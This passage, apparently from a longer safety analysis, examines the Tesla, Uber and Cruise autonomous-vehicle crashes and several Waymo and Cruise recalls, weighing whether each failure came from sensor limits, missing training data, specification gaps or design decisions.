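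The Delray Beach crash happened at about 6:17 in the morning, before sunrise, so a bright sky was not the cause. The camera software was also different, because Tesla and Mobileye had ended their partnership in 2016. This crash can't show what the camera in the Williston car recorded, but it shows that a Tesla could fail to brake for a crossing trailer without a bright sky or Mobileye's classifier.

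Federal investigators gave nearly the same probable cause for the second crash as for the one at Williston. The truck driver failed to yield, and the car driver relied too much on automation. They also named Tesla's failure to limit Autopilot to the conditions it was designed for as a contributing factor. Tesla had known about the hazard for almost three years when the second crash happened, so it is hard to blame that crash on a condition nobody had thought of.

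### Glare, fog and dust

Poor visibility is a separate problem from crossing traffic, and a later investigation of Tesla shows how to tell a sensing limit from a coverage gap. In October 2024, NHTSA began investigating Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more capable driver assistance system, after four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. The agency wanted to know whether the system could detect reduced visibility and respond appropriately.

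Unlike the car at Williston, which combined radar and cameras, these cars used cameras alone. NHTSA noted in a separate investigation of unexpected braking that Tesla had made this change in mid-2021. Radar still works in fog and dust, so it could have supplied information that a camera lacked.

Suppose a camera records brightness from 0 to 255, and low sun is shining into the lens. If the light from a pedestrian's coat and the light from the road behind it both exceed the top of that range, the camera records 255 for both. This is a sensing limit, because the image no longer shows the pedestrian and no number of training examples could teach a network to find them. If the camera instead records 240 for the coat and 236 for the road, a faint outline may remain. A network trained on few images with glare might miss this outline when one trained on many might find it, so the failure could be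 a coverage gap.

Engineers can distinguish the two cases by examining the raw images. If a person or a network with more training on glare can find the pedestrian in them, the information was there. Otherwise, the system needs a change other than more training, such as a better camera, a second type of sensor or a lower speed.

A failure can also involve both a sensor limit and a gap in the training data. When glare washes out a camera image, the image does not show whether a pedestrian is ahead. But a network can learn from examples to recognise the glare, and the car can then slow down or alert the driver. If the car does neither, the training data may have included too few examples of glare, or the designers may never have required a response.

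This distinction applies to Tesla's account of the Williston crash. If the trailer blended completely into the sky in the camera's image, the camera had a sensing limit. If an outline remained, more training images of pale trailers might have helped. Nobody outside Tesla can tell which of these happened, or whether the lighting mattered at all, without the camera's images from the crash.

### A specification gap, perhaps with a coverage gap behind it

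There is a good case for calling the Williston crash a coverage gap. NHTSA says in a footnote that the side of a tractor-trailer "would not be a 'true' target" in the data set of Mobileye's vision system. A network that has learned to recognize vehicles from behind may well miss one seen from the side. Tesla's feature for unclassified obstacles strengthens the case, because it suggests that Tesla wanted the car to stop for any large object across its lane. On this view, the requirement existed, at least in general terms, and the camera system did not meet it.

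But the footnote could mean either that the data set contained no trailer sides or that it contained many, labeled as non-targets. In the second case, the network had learned what its designers wanted, and adding more images with the same label would not have changed its behavior.

The answers to the four questions from the previous section are mixed. The camera's training data probably did not include crossing trailers as targets for braking. The car recorded no detection, although Tesla's account implies that the radar received a signal. More examples might have led the camera to identify the trailer, but the car would still not have braked unless the radar confirmed the detection. The radar system was designed for vehicles moving in the same direction as the car. The developers knew of the condition, since the industry had been testing for it years before.

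The main cause on the car's side was therefore a gap in the specification, which did not require the system to brake for crossing vehicles. Confidence in this is high because the NTSB's finding, the survey of manufacturers, the track tests and research that predates the crash all support it. Confidence is moderate that the camera's data also had a coverage gap, because the evidence is largely one regulator's brief description of a supplier's data set. Confidence is low that this gap contributed to the crash, because nobody has published a test of the same car with a retrained camera, a changed radar rule, or both. The role of lighting remains unproven.

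Even if the coverage gap contributed, Williston would be a poor example of a condition too unusual to list. The NTSB cites an estimate that 36% of US crashes happen at intersections.

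## The 2018 Uber crash in Tempe: a pedestrian detected but not recognised

At 9:58 pm on 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona, more than 100 metres from the nearest crosswalk. A Volvo SUV hit her at 39 mph and killed her. The car was driving itself, using an experimental system fitted by Uber's self-driving division, the Advanced Technologies Group. An operator in the driver's seat was responsible for watching the road and taking over in an emergency.

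Uber's car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before it hit her, and its logs record how the software labelled her from then on. The Tesla at Williston, by contrast, recorded no sign of the truck. Writers nonetheless often present the Uber crash as a case of software encountering something strange. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) reproduces an account that blames "unexpected inputs", and *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey, cites the crash among its reasons for testing on rare events.

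### From detection to impact

The timeline below comes from the NTSB's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), and its *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical report from the same investigation. The distances at 5.6 and 3.9 seconds are the NTSB's, and the others are estimates from the recorded speeds.

| Seconds before impact | Distance left | Label | Predicted path | Car's response |
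|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 107 m | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | 99 m | Other | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | 80 m | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | 74 m | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 72 to 52 m | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane | None |
| 2.6 | 50 m | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | 48 m | Bicycle | Along the left lane | None |
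| 1.5 | 28 m | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 22 m | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Recognises an emergency and holds back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | 4 m | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |

The operator took hold of the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it. The car had already slowed from 45 to 39 mph, but only because its route included a right turn at the next intersection.

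Some older figures still circulate. Urbanism Next's *Preliminary Report Highway HWY18MH010* summarises the NTSB's first account, in which the system detected the pedestrian about 6 seconds before impact and recognised an emergency 1.3 seconds before impact.

At 44 mph, the car could stop in about 21 metres if it braked as hard as the tyres and the road allowed. Uber's software capped deceleration below that level, at 7 metres per second squared, and limited how quickly braking could build up, so reaching the capped rate took 1.4 seconds. Within those limits, the car needed about 41 metres to stop, 25 while the braking built up and 16 at the capped rate.

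When the radar first detected Herzberg, the car therefore had more than twice the room it needed to stop. It could have stopped within its own limits if it had started braking as late as about two seconds before impact. Until then, the software did not predict that she would be in the car's path.

### A new object with every new label

Uber's software predicted an object's path from its past positions and from a goal that the software assigned based on the object's label. It normally assigned a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane the goal of continuing along that lane. It assigned no goal to an object labelled "other" and treated it as stationary.

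Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the object's past positions. That left it with a single position, from which it could not calculate speed or direction.

At 3.9 seconds, Herzberg had just entered the lane next to the car's. The lanes were 13.6 feet (4.1 metres) wide, and a person walking at 1.5 metres per second crosses that distance in less than three seconds. Two positions recorded a second apart would have shown her moving sideways towards the car's lane. The software instead treated her alternately as a stationary object in the next lane and a vehicle driving along it, neither of which would have been in the car's way. A Cruise robotaxi also lost track of a pedestrian in 2023, though only after another car had hit her, according to *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024).

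A steady label would not have been enough if it was wrong. The software labelled Herzberg a bicycle from 2.6 to 1.5 seconds before impact, and for nearly all of that time it predicted that she would continue along the left lane.

### No goal of crossing the road

The second problem was that the software assigned no goal to pedestrians who were not near a crosswalk. The NTSB writes that the design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The software could still predict a mid-block crossing from a pedestrian's measured velocity, but only if it kept labelling the person as a pedestrian, and it never labelled Herzberg as one.

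Some news reports described a more severe limitation. NBC Boston quotes an NTSB document saying that the car could not classify an object as a pedestrian "unless that object was near a crosswalk", and IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude Toward* reported the same. The final report is ambiguous. One passage attributes the missing label to the lack of a crosswalk. Another says that the system could identify pedestrians but would not assign them the goal of jaywalking, and that it failed to classify Herzberg because identifying objects is hard for any such system. If the software reserved the pedestrian label for people near crosswalks, no number of training images would have produced it on this stretch of road.

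### One second without braking

When the software recognised an emergency, it held back braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked that the hazard was real and looked for another path. Uber called this delay "action suppression" and had added it because it was concerned that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. The software didn't alert the operator when the delay began.

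After the delay, the car would brake as hard as its limits allowed only if that would prevent the collision. If a collision was unavoidable, it would sound an alert and slow down gradually, even if braking hard would have made the crash less severe. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* describes emergency braking as disabled, but the car could still brake hard after the delay to avoid a crash.

Removing the delay alone would have done little to protect Herzberg, because by then the car could not stop within its braking limits and so would not have braked hard anyway. Even if Uber had also allowed braking to make a crash less severe, a rough calculation puts the impact speed above 30 mph because of the cap on how quickly braking could build up. Without that cap, immediate braking at 7 metres per second squared would have reduced it to about 17 mph. The system's failure to make a correct prediction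 during the previous four seconds mattered more than the delay.

The Volvo also had its own automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians and cyclists. It switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, because Uber's radars used the same frequencies as Volvo's and the brake module could not prioritise commands from two systems.

Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. Its system avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, also tested a real car. It drove a standard 2017 XC90 at a crash dummy that was pushing a bicycle across a closed course, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed down considerably before hitting it. These results suggest that the scene was not beyond the technology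 of 2018.

### The operator and the company

The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she had put the phone. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond in time to prevent the crash.

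The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated system because her phone distracted her. It found that Uber contributed to the crash by assessing safety risks inadequately, overseeing operators ineffectively, and lacking measures against automation complacency, the tendency of people to stop paying attention to a system that rarely fails. It attributed all three failures to Uber's inadequate safety culture. The other contributing factors were Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's weak oversight of automated vehicle testing.

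Investigators found that Uber's self-driving division had more than 1,000 employees but no safety division, no formal safety plan and no dedicated safety manager. Its head of operations managed safety as an extra duty, without experience in safety management. The cars had cameras facing the operators, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings. When the company did review footage, between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy.

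Uber had also removed a safeguard about five months before the crash. Until the autumn of 2017, each car carried two people, one to watch the road and one to take notes. The company then gave both jobs to a single operator, which let it run more cars.

Ryan, Porter and colleagues (2024), in *What's my role?*, argue that shortcomings elsewhere, including the system's late warning, left the operator with more of the risk. They report that prosecutors said in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, but that the operator later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

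### An ordinary way to cross a road

People often cross roads between intersections. In a statement attached to the final report, NTSB vice chairman Bruce Landsberg called the crash "predictable and avoidable" and noted that over 70% of US pedestrian deaths occur between intersections and nearly 75% in the dark.

Uber knew about the hazard too. Its operator training covered jaywalking pedestrians, using motorised dummies on a closed course, and operators told investigators that they routinely encountered jaywalkers while the cars were driving themselves. Uber's cars had driven the 11.2-mile test route about 50,000 times, a total of about 560,000 miles. The company's recordings very probably included people crossing mid-block, although recordings become training examples only if someone selects and labels them.

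In effect, Uber relied on the operator to respond to jaywalkers. It could do this because the car was a supervised test vehicle, not part of a deployed service. The company had stopped carrying passengers in its test cars in November 2017. Developers expect a prototype to have faults that its operator must catch, so the crash is weak evidence about what a company would still have missed when it removed the operator.

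### Would more images have helped?

NTSB investigators who visited the crash site at night found the visibility considerably better than the dashboard video suggests. A police officer driving the same car could see a colleague with a bicycle when the car was 637 feet (194 metres) from the point of impact. In the video, Herzberg becomes visible only about two seconds before the impact, and the crash at first looked like a failure to see in the dark. *Enabling Pedestrian Safety using Computer Vision Techniques* (2018) ran several object detectors on that video to test whether they could find her sooner.

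Radar and lidar emit their own signals, so they don't depend on street lighting. Both detected Herzberg more than five seconds before the impact, which rules out a sensing limit as the main explanation. Within two months of the crash, *Uber Reportedly Knows Why Its Self-Driving Tech Didn’t Prevent the Deadly Arizona* (Meyer, 2018) relayed a report that Uber blamed the software that decides whether to avoid an object.

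The unstable label is where a coverage gap is most plausible. A person pushing a bicycle has features of both a pedestrian and a cyclist, and a classifier trained on few such people might well switch between labels. Uber could have added thousands of labelled examples. Their effect would have depended on the label that Uber's annotators chose:

- If they had labelled the examples as pedestrians, the software might have kept that label for Herzberg, measured her velocity and predicted that she would cross. More data could then have prevented the crash.
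- If they had labelled them as bicycles, the software would probably have predicted more consistently that she would continue along the left lane.

More training examples would not have changed the rule that discarded an object's tracking history when its classification changed, because engineers wrote that rule. They also would not have added crossing mid-block to the goals the software could assign to pedestrians. At best, they could have made the classification more stable, so that the history was not discarded and the missing goal mattered less.

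The gap in Uber's specification may have led to a gap in its training data. *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025) gives a similar example, in which a car cannot predict the behaviour of pedestrians behind parked vehicles because its specification never mentioned hidden areas. One remedy is to require training data with such areas labelled. Uber might likewise have collected more examples of mid-block crossings if it had required its system to handle them. If so, the lack of data was a consequence of the design rather than the original fault.

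Some of Uber's researchers were working on a related problem. In *Identifying Unknown Instances for Autonomous Driving*, Wong, Wang and colleagues (2019) argued that cars need training to identify more than known classes of object. In one of their data sets, annotators had labelled only vehicles, pedestrians, motorbikes and roads. The researchers trained a network to group lidar points into separate objects even when none of the classes fitted. In tests, it picked out about two-thirds of unusual objects such as forklifts and horses. This method is meant for objects that a car would otherwise miss, but the car in Tempe detected Herzberg. It already had the label "other" for things it could not identify, but no way to predict that an object with that label might move.

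### What Uber changed

Uber resumed testing on public roads in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at up to 25 mph. It had changed the software in several ways:

- An object's history now survived a change of label.
- Crossing mid-block became a possible goal for pedestrians.
- Action suppression was gone, and the car could brake hard to make a crash less severe.
- Braking could build up four times as quickly.

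Volvo's emergency braking now stayed on while Uber's system was driving, and each car again carried two people. Uber reported no increase in hard braking caused by false alarms, although it had tested this only at low speeds.

At the NTSB's request, Uber ran the recorded sensor data through a September 2018 version of the software to assess how the changes would have affected the crash. Uber told investigators that the new version would have classified Herzberg as a pedestrian when she was about 88 metres away, 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact. It said the software would have predicted that she was crossing into the car's path, started braking more than four seconds before the original impact, and avoided her.

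The result is plausible, since 88 metres is more than twice the distance that even the old limits required. But Uber ran the test itself, on a scene that its engineers had known for six months, and the new version included changes that Uber did not describe. The correct label could have come from more training data, a different model or the removal of a rule about crosswalks. Uber did not publish a run with only the classifier replaced or only the history rule changed, so the test does not show which change would have been enough.

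### A moving object that the software could not name

A representation gap fits the crash best of the six causes. The software had no way to represent an object of uncertain type that was moving across the road. If it could not settle on a label, it could not use the object's movement, and if it had no label at all, it assumed the object was not moving. Confidence in this is high because the logged predictions failed when the labelling did, and Uber explained the rules to investigators. Confidence is also high that design decisions made the outcome worse. Uber limited and delayed the car's braking, and switched off Volvo's system without fully replacing its functions.

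Confidence is low that gaps in the classifier's training data contributed to the crash. Neither NTSB report describes that data, and the possible rule about crosswalks could explain the missing "pedestrian" label even with enough examples in the training data. If there was a gap, the car still did not need to classify Herzberg correctly to avoid her, because her positions over the previous few seconds would have shown where she was going.

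## The 2023 Cruise crash in San Francisco: a pedestrian trapped under the car

At about 9:29 pm on 2 October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi ran over a pedestrian in San Francisco. The car had no operator, unlike the prototype in Tempe, where Uber relied on one to catch the car's mistakes. Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, had offered driverless rides in San Francisco since September 2021 and charged for them since June 2022, so the robotaxi's failure is evidence about a system that its developer considered ready to drive alone.

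The robotaxi, an adapted Chevrolet Bolt with nobody on board, was waiting at a red light beside a Nissan with a human driver. When the light changed, both cars started across Market Street. A woman began to cross on the far side against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She walked through the robotaxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's, with oncoming traffic ahead of her. The Nissan hit her without braking and threw her into the robotaxi's lane. The robotaxi ran over her, stopped, and then drove on for about 20 feet (6 metres) with her trapped underneath. The Nissan's driver fled.

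Most of the public evidence is in Cruise's (2024) filing to California's utilities regulator. It contains a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel on how the company dealt with officials, and a technical analysis of the crash by Exponent, an engineering consultancy. Cruise hired both firms, supplied the data Exponent used, and redacted much of the technical analysis before publishing it. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, combines the timings from both documents into one timeline and advises readers to assume that both present Cruise as favourably as possible.

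The main events were these, with times counted from the moment the robotaxi hit the woman:

| Seconds | Event | Robotaxi's speed |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | She enters the crosswalk | 5.5 mph |
| −5.3 | She leaves the robotaxi's lane | 13.5 mph |
| −4.8 | Her predicted path and the Nissan's are consistent with a collision | About 15 mph |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph | 17.6 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane | 18.4 mph |
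| −0.25 | The software commands braking and steering | 19.1 mph |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her | 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 | The robotaxi stops | 0 |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over | Rises to 7.7 mph |
| 8.8 | It stops for good | 0 |

### Before the Nissan hit her

At this stage, the software had been tracking the woman for more than 30 seconds with the correct label. It was also tracking the Nissan, and a learned model predicted where each of them would go.

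At 4.8 seconds before the robotaxi's impact, the predicted paths of the Nissan and the woman were consistent with a collision. The planning software compared each path with the robotaxi's route and found no conflict. According to Exponent, it did not account for the possibility that the Nissan and the woman might hit each other. The robotaxi shifted slightly to the right in its lane, possibly because of her, and kept accelerating.

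When a driver's path crosses a pedestrian's, it is only a weak sign that the driver will hit them, because drivers approach pedestrians all the time and nearly always brake. Suppose that paths cross like this 10,000 times for every time a driver hits someone. A robotaxi that braked hard each time would almost always do so needlessly, and might cause collisions. Easing off the accelerator would do much less harm.

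The Nissan hit the woman 2.9 seconds before the robotaxi did, one lane away and in view of the robotaxi's camera. This was a much stronger warning than the robotaxi had before, but it held its speed for about another second and then sped up. Based on its recorded speeds, the robotaxi was roughly 23 metres from where it would hit her when the Nissan struck her. Moderate braking at that moment, at 3 metres per second squared, would have stopped it in about 12 metres, including a short delay before the brakes responded.

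Exponent concluded that the robotaxi might not have been able to avoid the pedestrian even if it had reacted to the Nissan hitting her. That is hard to reconcile with its finding that the robotaxi could have avoided her by braking as late as 0.78 seconds before impact. After the Nissan hit her, the software had about two seconds to recognise the collision before it was too late to brake.

A human driver would have had more difficulty avoiding the pedestrian. Exponent allows two to three seconds for a driver to respond to an unexpected hazard at night, and another 1.1 to 1.2 seconds to brake to a stop. The total of 3.1 to 4.2 seconds is longer than the 2.9 seconds available. Some drivers would have noticed the collision and braked, but Exponent thinks a reasonable driver would probably have hit her.

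Koopman also criticises the robotaxi for accelerating earlier, from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph, during the 2.6 seconds that the woman spent in its lane. It sped up because its learned model predicted that she would be out of the way in time. California law requires drivers approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk to take due care, and to slow down or take other action as necessary for the pedestrian's safety. Koopman considers the acceleration a potential violation, though the words "other action" make this debatable.

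The prediction was correct, so more training examples would not have improved it. The decision to accelerate based on it was questionable, because a slower car would have had more time to respond to what followed.

### From the Nissan's impact to the robotaxi's

The Nissan carried the woman for about 1.7 seconds, first on its hood and then on its roof. The robotaxi's software lost track of her during that time, and afterwards tracked and classified her only intermittently. The software last classified her correctly about 0.3 seconds before the robotaxi hit her.

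The software still detected something in the space ahead, but it commanded the car to brake and steer right only a quarter of a second before impact. The car had slowed by just 0.5 mph when it hit her. Like Uber's software in Tempe, Cruise's could respond to an object it could not label consistently, but only once the object was in the car's path.

The woman landed face down about 21.5 feet (6.55 metres) ahead of the robotaxi. Exponent calculated that a braking command at that moment, 0.78 seconds before impact, would have avoided contact. Koopman concludes that the collision was physically avoidable.

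That is true, but the calculation leaves no time for the software to recognise her. At 18.4 mph, a car braking at 0.8 g needs about 4.3 metres to stop. It would cover the other 2.2 metres in about 0.27 seconds, and the brakes could easily take that long to respond to the command. The software would therefore have had to issue the command the instant she landed, but it took about half a second longer. Luu, who published detailed notes on the Quinn Emanuel report, found that delay surprising, but a former industry executive whom Luu consulted did not.

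To avoid hitting her, the software needed to anticipate that she could end up in the car's path, and either track her movement onto and off the Nissan or slow down as soon as the Nissan hit her. Braking a little late could still have made the impact less severe, but Exponent did not calculate by how much.

A shortage of training examples is most plausible here, because recordings of ordinary driving contain many people walking across roads but very few tumbling over the roof of a car. A tracker trained on more examples of such falls might have continued to track the pedestrian.

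In an abstract published by MLconf, a machine-learning conference, Cruise described a "Continuous Learning Machine" for handling the infrequent events that are hardest to predict, such as unexpected jaywalking. Such a system can make better use of rare recordings, but it cannot find events the fleet never recorded. Developers would probably have to use simulation or staged tests with dummies to get data on a person thrown by a car.

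Koopman argues that the software should not have been able to "forget" a pedestrian whom a car had just hit a few feet away. Besides improving tracking, engineers could write a rule that treats a pedestrian who disappears from tracking as still nearby until the sensors show otherwise. This rule would not require new examples of people flying through the air.

### Why the robotaxi moved again

After a collision, Cruise's software either kept the car where it had stopped or pulled it out of traffic. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023), the choice depended on factors such as who else was involved, which part of the car was hit and how severe the collision seemed.

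To work out which part of the car was hit, the software checked where it had been tracking the object just before contact. By then, the lidar sensors that fed this check could detect only one of the woman's legs, which was bent up and out towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact. This triggered what Exponent calls an "outermost lane stop", a milder response than the emergency stop that would have followed a frontal impact.

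The robotaxi was already in the outermost lane, so it could have satisfied that instruction by staying still. But Cruise's digital map mislabelled the edge of the lane, and the software did not accept the position as a suitable stopping place. The car set off again about a twentieth of a second after stopping.

The car reached 7.7 mph as it dragged the woman. A camera on its left side showed her feet and lower legs the whole time. The software briefly detected her legs but did not classify or track them.

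A different safeguard ended the dragging. The woman's body resisted the car's motion, and the left rear wheel turned at a different rate from the others. According to Luu's notes, the software classified this mismatch as a failed wheel-speed sensor. It then entered a degraded state, a mode for malfunctions, and stopped the car. Cruise had programmed its cars to travel up to 100 feet (30 metres) while looking for a place to stop, so the dragging could have continued much further.

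Better classification would not have kept the car stationary. Exponent explains that after a collision, the software treated all objects like pedestrians, including those it could not identify, unless they were motor vehicles or similarly large. If Cruise had added training images that only made the "pedestrian" label more stable, the robotaxi would still have recorded a side impact and pulled over.

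More accurate tracking might have prevented the mistake by showing that the pedestrian was in front of the car. The camera image also contained enough information to reveal someone underneath, so the lidar's blocked view does not fully explain the failure. A detector trained on people lying against or under cars might have recognised her legs. The next day, Cruise's safety and engineering teams asked whether to ground the fleet while they worked on a quick fix for problems including detecting pedestrians under a vehicle, but two senior executives decided to keep the fleet running.

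### How a safety manoeuvre increased the danger

The robotaxi was trying to reach a minimal risk condition, its stopped fallback state. A car stopped in a traffic lane can obstruct other vehicles or be struck from behind, so moving to the side is often sensible after a minor scrape with another car.

Cruise also had a reason to keep lanes clear, because its stranded robotaxis had blocked streets in San Francisco and drawn widespread criticism. Koopman suggests that this criticism may have influenced the design, although neither investigation shows that it did.

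Pulling over was useful only if moving was safer than staying still. With a person under the car, staying still was far safer, but the software did not check that the space underneath was clear. The car moved even though the software had just registered an impact with something its own rules required it to treat as a possible person.

Koopman argues that before a car moves after a collision, its system should locate every vulnerable road user, including anyone underneath, and wait briefly for a remote worker to assess the scene. Cruise's remote assistants connected within about five seconds of the impact, when the car was already pulling over. One later recalled being able to "see and hear the bumps", according to an interviewer's notes. If the car had waited ten seconds, one of them might have been able to keep it still, though the video reached them with a slight delay.

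Exponent's comparison with human drivers is much less favourable to the robotaxi at this stage. Exponent says an alert and attentive driver would have known that some kind of impact had occurred and "would not have continued driving without further investigating the situation". The driver would not have needed to identify what the car had hit.

### The recall of November 2023

Cruise recalled 950 copies of its driverless software. Its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), submitted on 2 November, describes the defect as a collision detection system that could make a car pull over when it should remain stationary. Cruise updated the system and said that, with the update, the robotaxi would have stayed where it was on 2 October. The company installed the update on its supervised test cars and promised to install it on the driverless fleet before resuming service.

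Cruise did not say in either recall filing whether it retrained a model, changed a rule or did both. On the official form, the cause of the defect is listed as "NR", for "not reported". The recall also covered only the car's behavior after an impact, so a car with the update might still have run over the woman after failing to respond to the Nissan's collision.

Cruise (2023) estimated that, without the update, its cars could have had a similar collision, with a risk of serious injury, once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven just over five million miles by the time of the crash. Those rates imply between 0.05 and 0.5 such collisions over that distance, so Cruise probably had no recording of one. The estimate is Cruise's own and spans a factor of ten, but it supports describing this kind of collision as rare.

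Cruise had already issued another recall that year after a collision with a bus, which it reported in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* on articulated vehicles. Cruise acknowledged that California suspended its driverless permits partly because the company failed to disclose the dragging at a meeting with regulators the morning after the October crash.

NHTSA had meanwhile opened a broader investigation into whether Cruise's cars were cautious enough around pedestrians. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) says that Cruise identified 1,113 reports of conflicts with pedestrians. Five involved a collision, and three of those caused injuries. In all five, the robotaxi had tried to avoid the pedestrian. NHTSA closed the case in January 2025, citing the recall and the end of Cruise's operations. It did not decide whether the software should have anticipated the danger when the Nissan hit the woman.

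### Could Cruise have foreseen it?

Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, reportedly called the crash extremely rare and an "edge case". Cruise wrote in its talking points for NHTSA that it was unreasonable to expect the Nissan to speed up, hit the woman and send her over the car into the robotaxi's lane.

In private messages after a meeting with California officials, a Cruise lawyer called their expectations "a little unrealistic", and she and a colleague described the officials' questions as insane hypotheticals. The messages, which Luu transcribed, are about predicting that another driver would hit someone and braking in advance. Koopman instead interprets the remarks as being about the difficulty of tracking a pedestrian through such an impact.

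That is harder than tracking someone a car has already hit, so the remarks do not show that Cruise thought tracking her was unrealistic. The remarks are also weak evidence of what Cruise's engineers had considered beforehand, because they came from a lawyer and a government-affairs executive the day after the crash, when the company was defending itself.

Koopman replies that other people will inevitably cause accidents around a robotaxi, and that it must respond reasonably to nearly all of them. For example, the woman might have noticed the Nissan and run back across the robotaxi's lane. The cues available to the robotaxi included a pedestrian stopped in traffic, a car approaching her, the collision and the Nissan's sudden braking. Koopman thinks developers should not dismiss a scenario because it seems unreasonable to them.

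Those cues are easier to pick out after the event than while driving. Pedestrians often wait between lanes in a city, and a car probably should not brake for every one of them. But the Nissan had just hit a person at the edge of the robotaxi's path, and the software did not need to predict exactly where she would land in order to slow down.

How foreseeable the crash was also depends on how specifically one describes it. Perhaps nobody at Cruise had imagined a pedestrian going over the roof of a Nissan and landing in front of a robotaxi. But Cruise said in its recall that the defect could appear when a robotaxi hit someone who was "low on the ground" ahead of it, which could include someone who had tripped or fainted in the road.

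Once Cruise knew what to look for, it spent about three weeks searching its driving records and simulating similar circumstances. The simulations show that developers could test the response to this scenario without waiting for another person to be run over, although they do not prove that anyone would have thought of it before the crash.

### A separate verdict for each phase

Of the three well-known cases, the Cruise crash is the strongest example of an unforeseen combination of events. The industry already knew about crossing trucks before the Williston crash, and Uber knew about jaywalkers before the Tempe crash. In San Francisco, familiar events occurred in an unusual sequence, and the software failed at more than one point.

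The most likely fault before the Nissan hit the woman was a specification gap. Cruise's planning software looked for conflicts with the car's own route and did not consider a collision between two other road users. Confidence is moderate because Exponent states what the software failed to consider, but the public record does not include the software's requirements. The prediction model's training data may also have included too few recordings of such collisions, but confidence that this mattered is low. Even if the model had predicted the collision, the planner would still have had to act on that prediction.

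A gap in the training data could plausibly explain the software's behavior between the two impacts. Cruise's data probably contained few or no examples of a person tumbling over a car, since cars rarely record this. It is much less certain that more examples would have prevented the robotaxi from hitting the pedestrian. They might have helped the software track her, but no one has published a test with a retrained tracker, and the software could have avoided her by responding to the Nissan's collision instead.

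A decision failure is the best explanation for the pullover, and confidence in it is high. A blocked lidar view and a map error contributed, but the software had detected a collision with something it had to treat as a possible person, and it moved the car anyway. Exponent's analysis and Cruise's recall both attribute the movement to the post-collision system. Training data for recognising people under cars may also have been lacking, but confidence that this contributed is low.

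No public document separates the injuries caused by the first impact from those caused by the dragging. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said the pullover increased the risk of further injury and may have caused it, and Koopman has no doubt it made the injuries much worse. A rule requiring the car to stay still after hitting anything that might be a person, until someone had checked the scene, would have prevented the dragging without new training examples.

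## Collisions with unusual vehicles and objects: a bus, a towed pickup, a pole and gates

About six months before the dragging in San Francisco, another driverless Cruise car ran into the back of a city bus there. The collision is much less well known because it damaged only a fender and injured nobody. Waymo has since recalled its software over collisions with a pickup being towed backwards at an angle, a utility pole in an alley, and gates and chains. On the face of it, these collisions are better candidates for missing training data than the famous crashes, because trucks turn across highways every day, while few drivers have ever come up behind a pickup being towed that way.

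The main evidence is Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023) and Waymo's Part 573 reports *24E-013* (2024), *24E-049* (2024) and *25E-034* (2025).

| | Collisions | Systems recalled | Update installed | Report filed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise, articulated bus | 1, on 23 March 2023 | 300 | 25 March 2023 | 3 April 2023 |
| Waymo, towed pickup | 2, on 11 December 2023 | 444 | 20 December 2023 to 12 January 2024 | February 2024 |
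| Waymo, utility pole | 1, on 21 May 2024 | 672 | 29 May to 6 June 2024 | 10 June 2024 |
| Waymo, gates and chains | 16, from December 2022 to December 2024 | 1,212 | 7 November to 26 December 2024 | 12 May 2025 |

The published pickup report is dated 16 February 2024, but NHTSA (2024) recorded the date as 13 February. The report also dates a decision by Waymo's safety board to February 2023, ten months before the collisions, presumably a slip for 2024.

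None of the four reports gives a cause for the defect, just as Cruise gave none after the dragging. Readers have to infer the cause from the description of what went wrong.

### A bus that bends

Prediction software often treats a vehicle as one rigid body with a position, a heading and a speed. That works for a car, which travels roughly where it points, but an articulated bus has two rigid sections connected by a joint. When it pulls out from a stop, the front section swings into the lane while the rear still points along the kerb, so no single heading is right for both. If the software takes the bus's heading from the rear section, it will predict that the bus will stay beside the kerb. *A Geometric Approach to On-road Motion Planning* (2020) therefore describes a tractor and trailer with an extra variable for the angle at the joint.

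Cruise's *Why We Do AV Software Recalls* reports that the car had detected both sections of the bus, recognized that it could bend at the joint, and predicted that the rear section would follow the path of the front. As the bus pulled out ahead of the car, its rear section hid the front one. The bus slowed within a few seconds, but the software still predicted that the hidden front section would keep moving and that the rear would follow. The car therefore braked late and hit the bus at about 10 mph.

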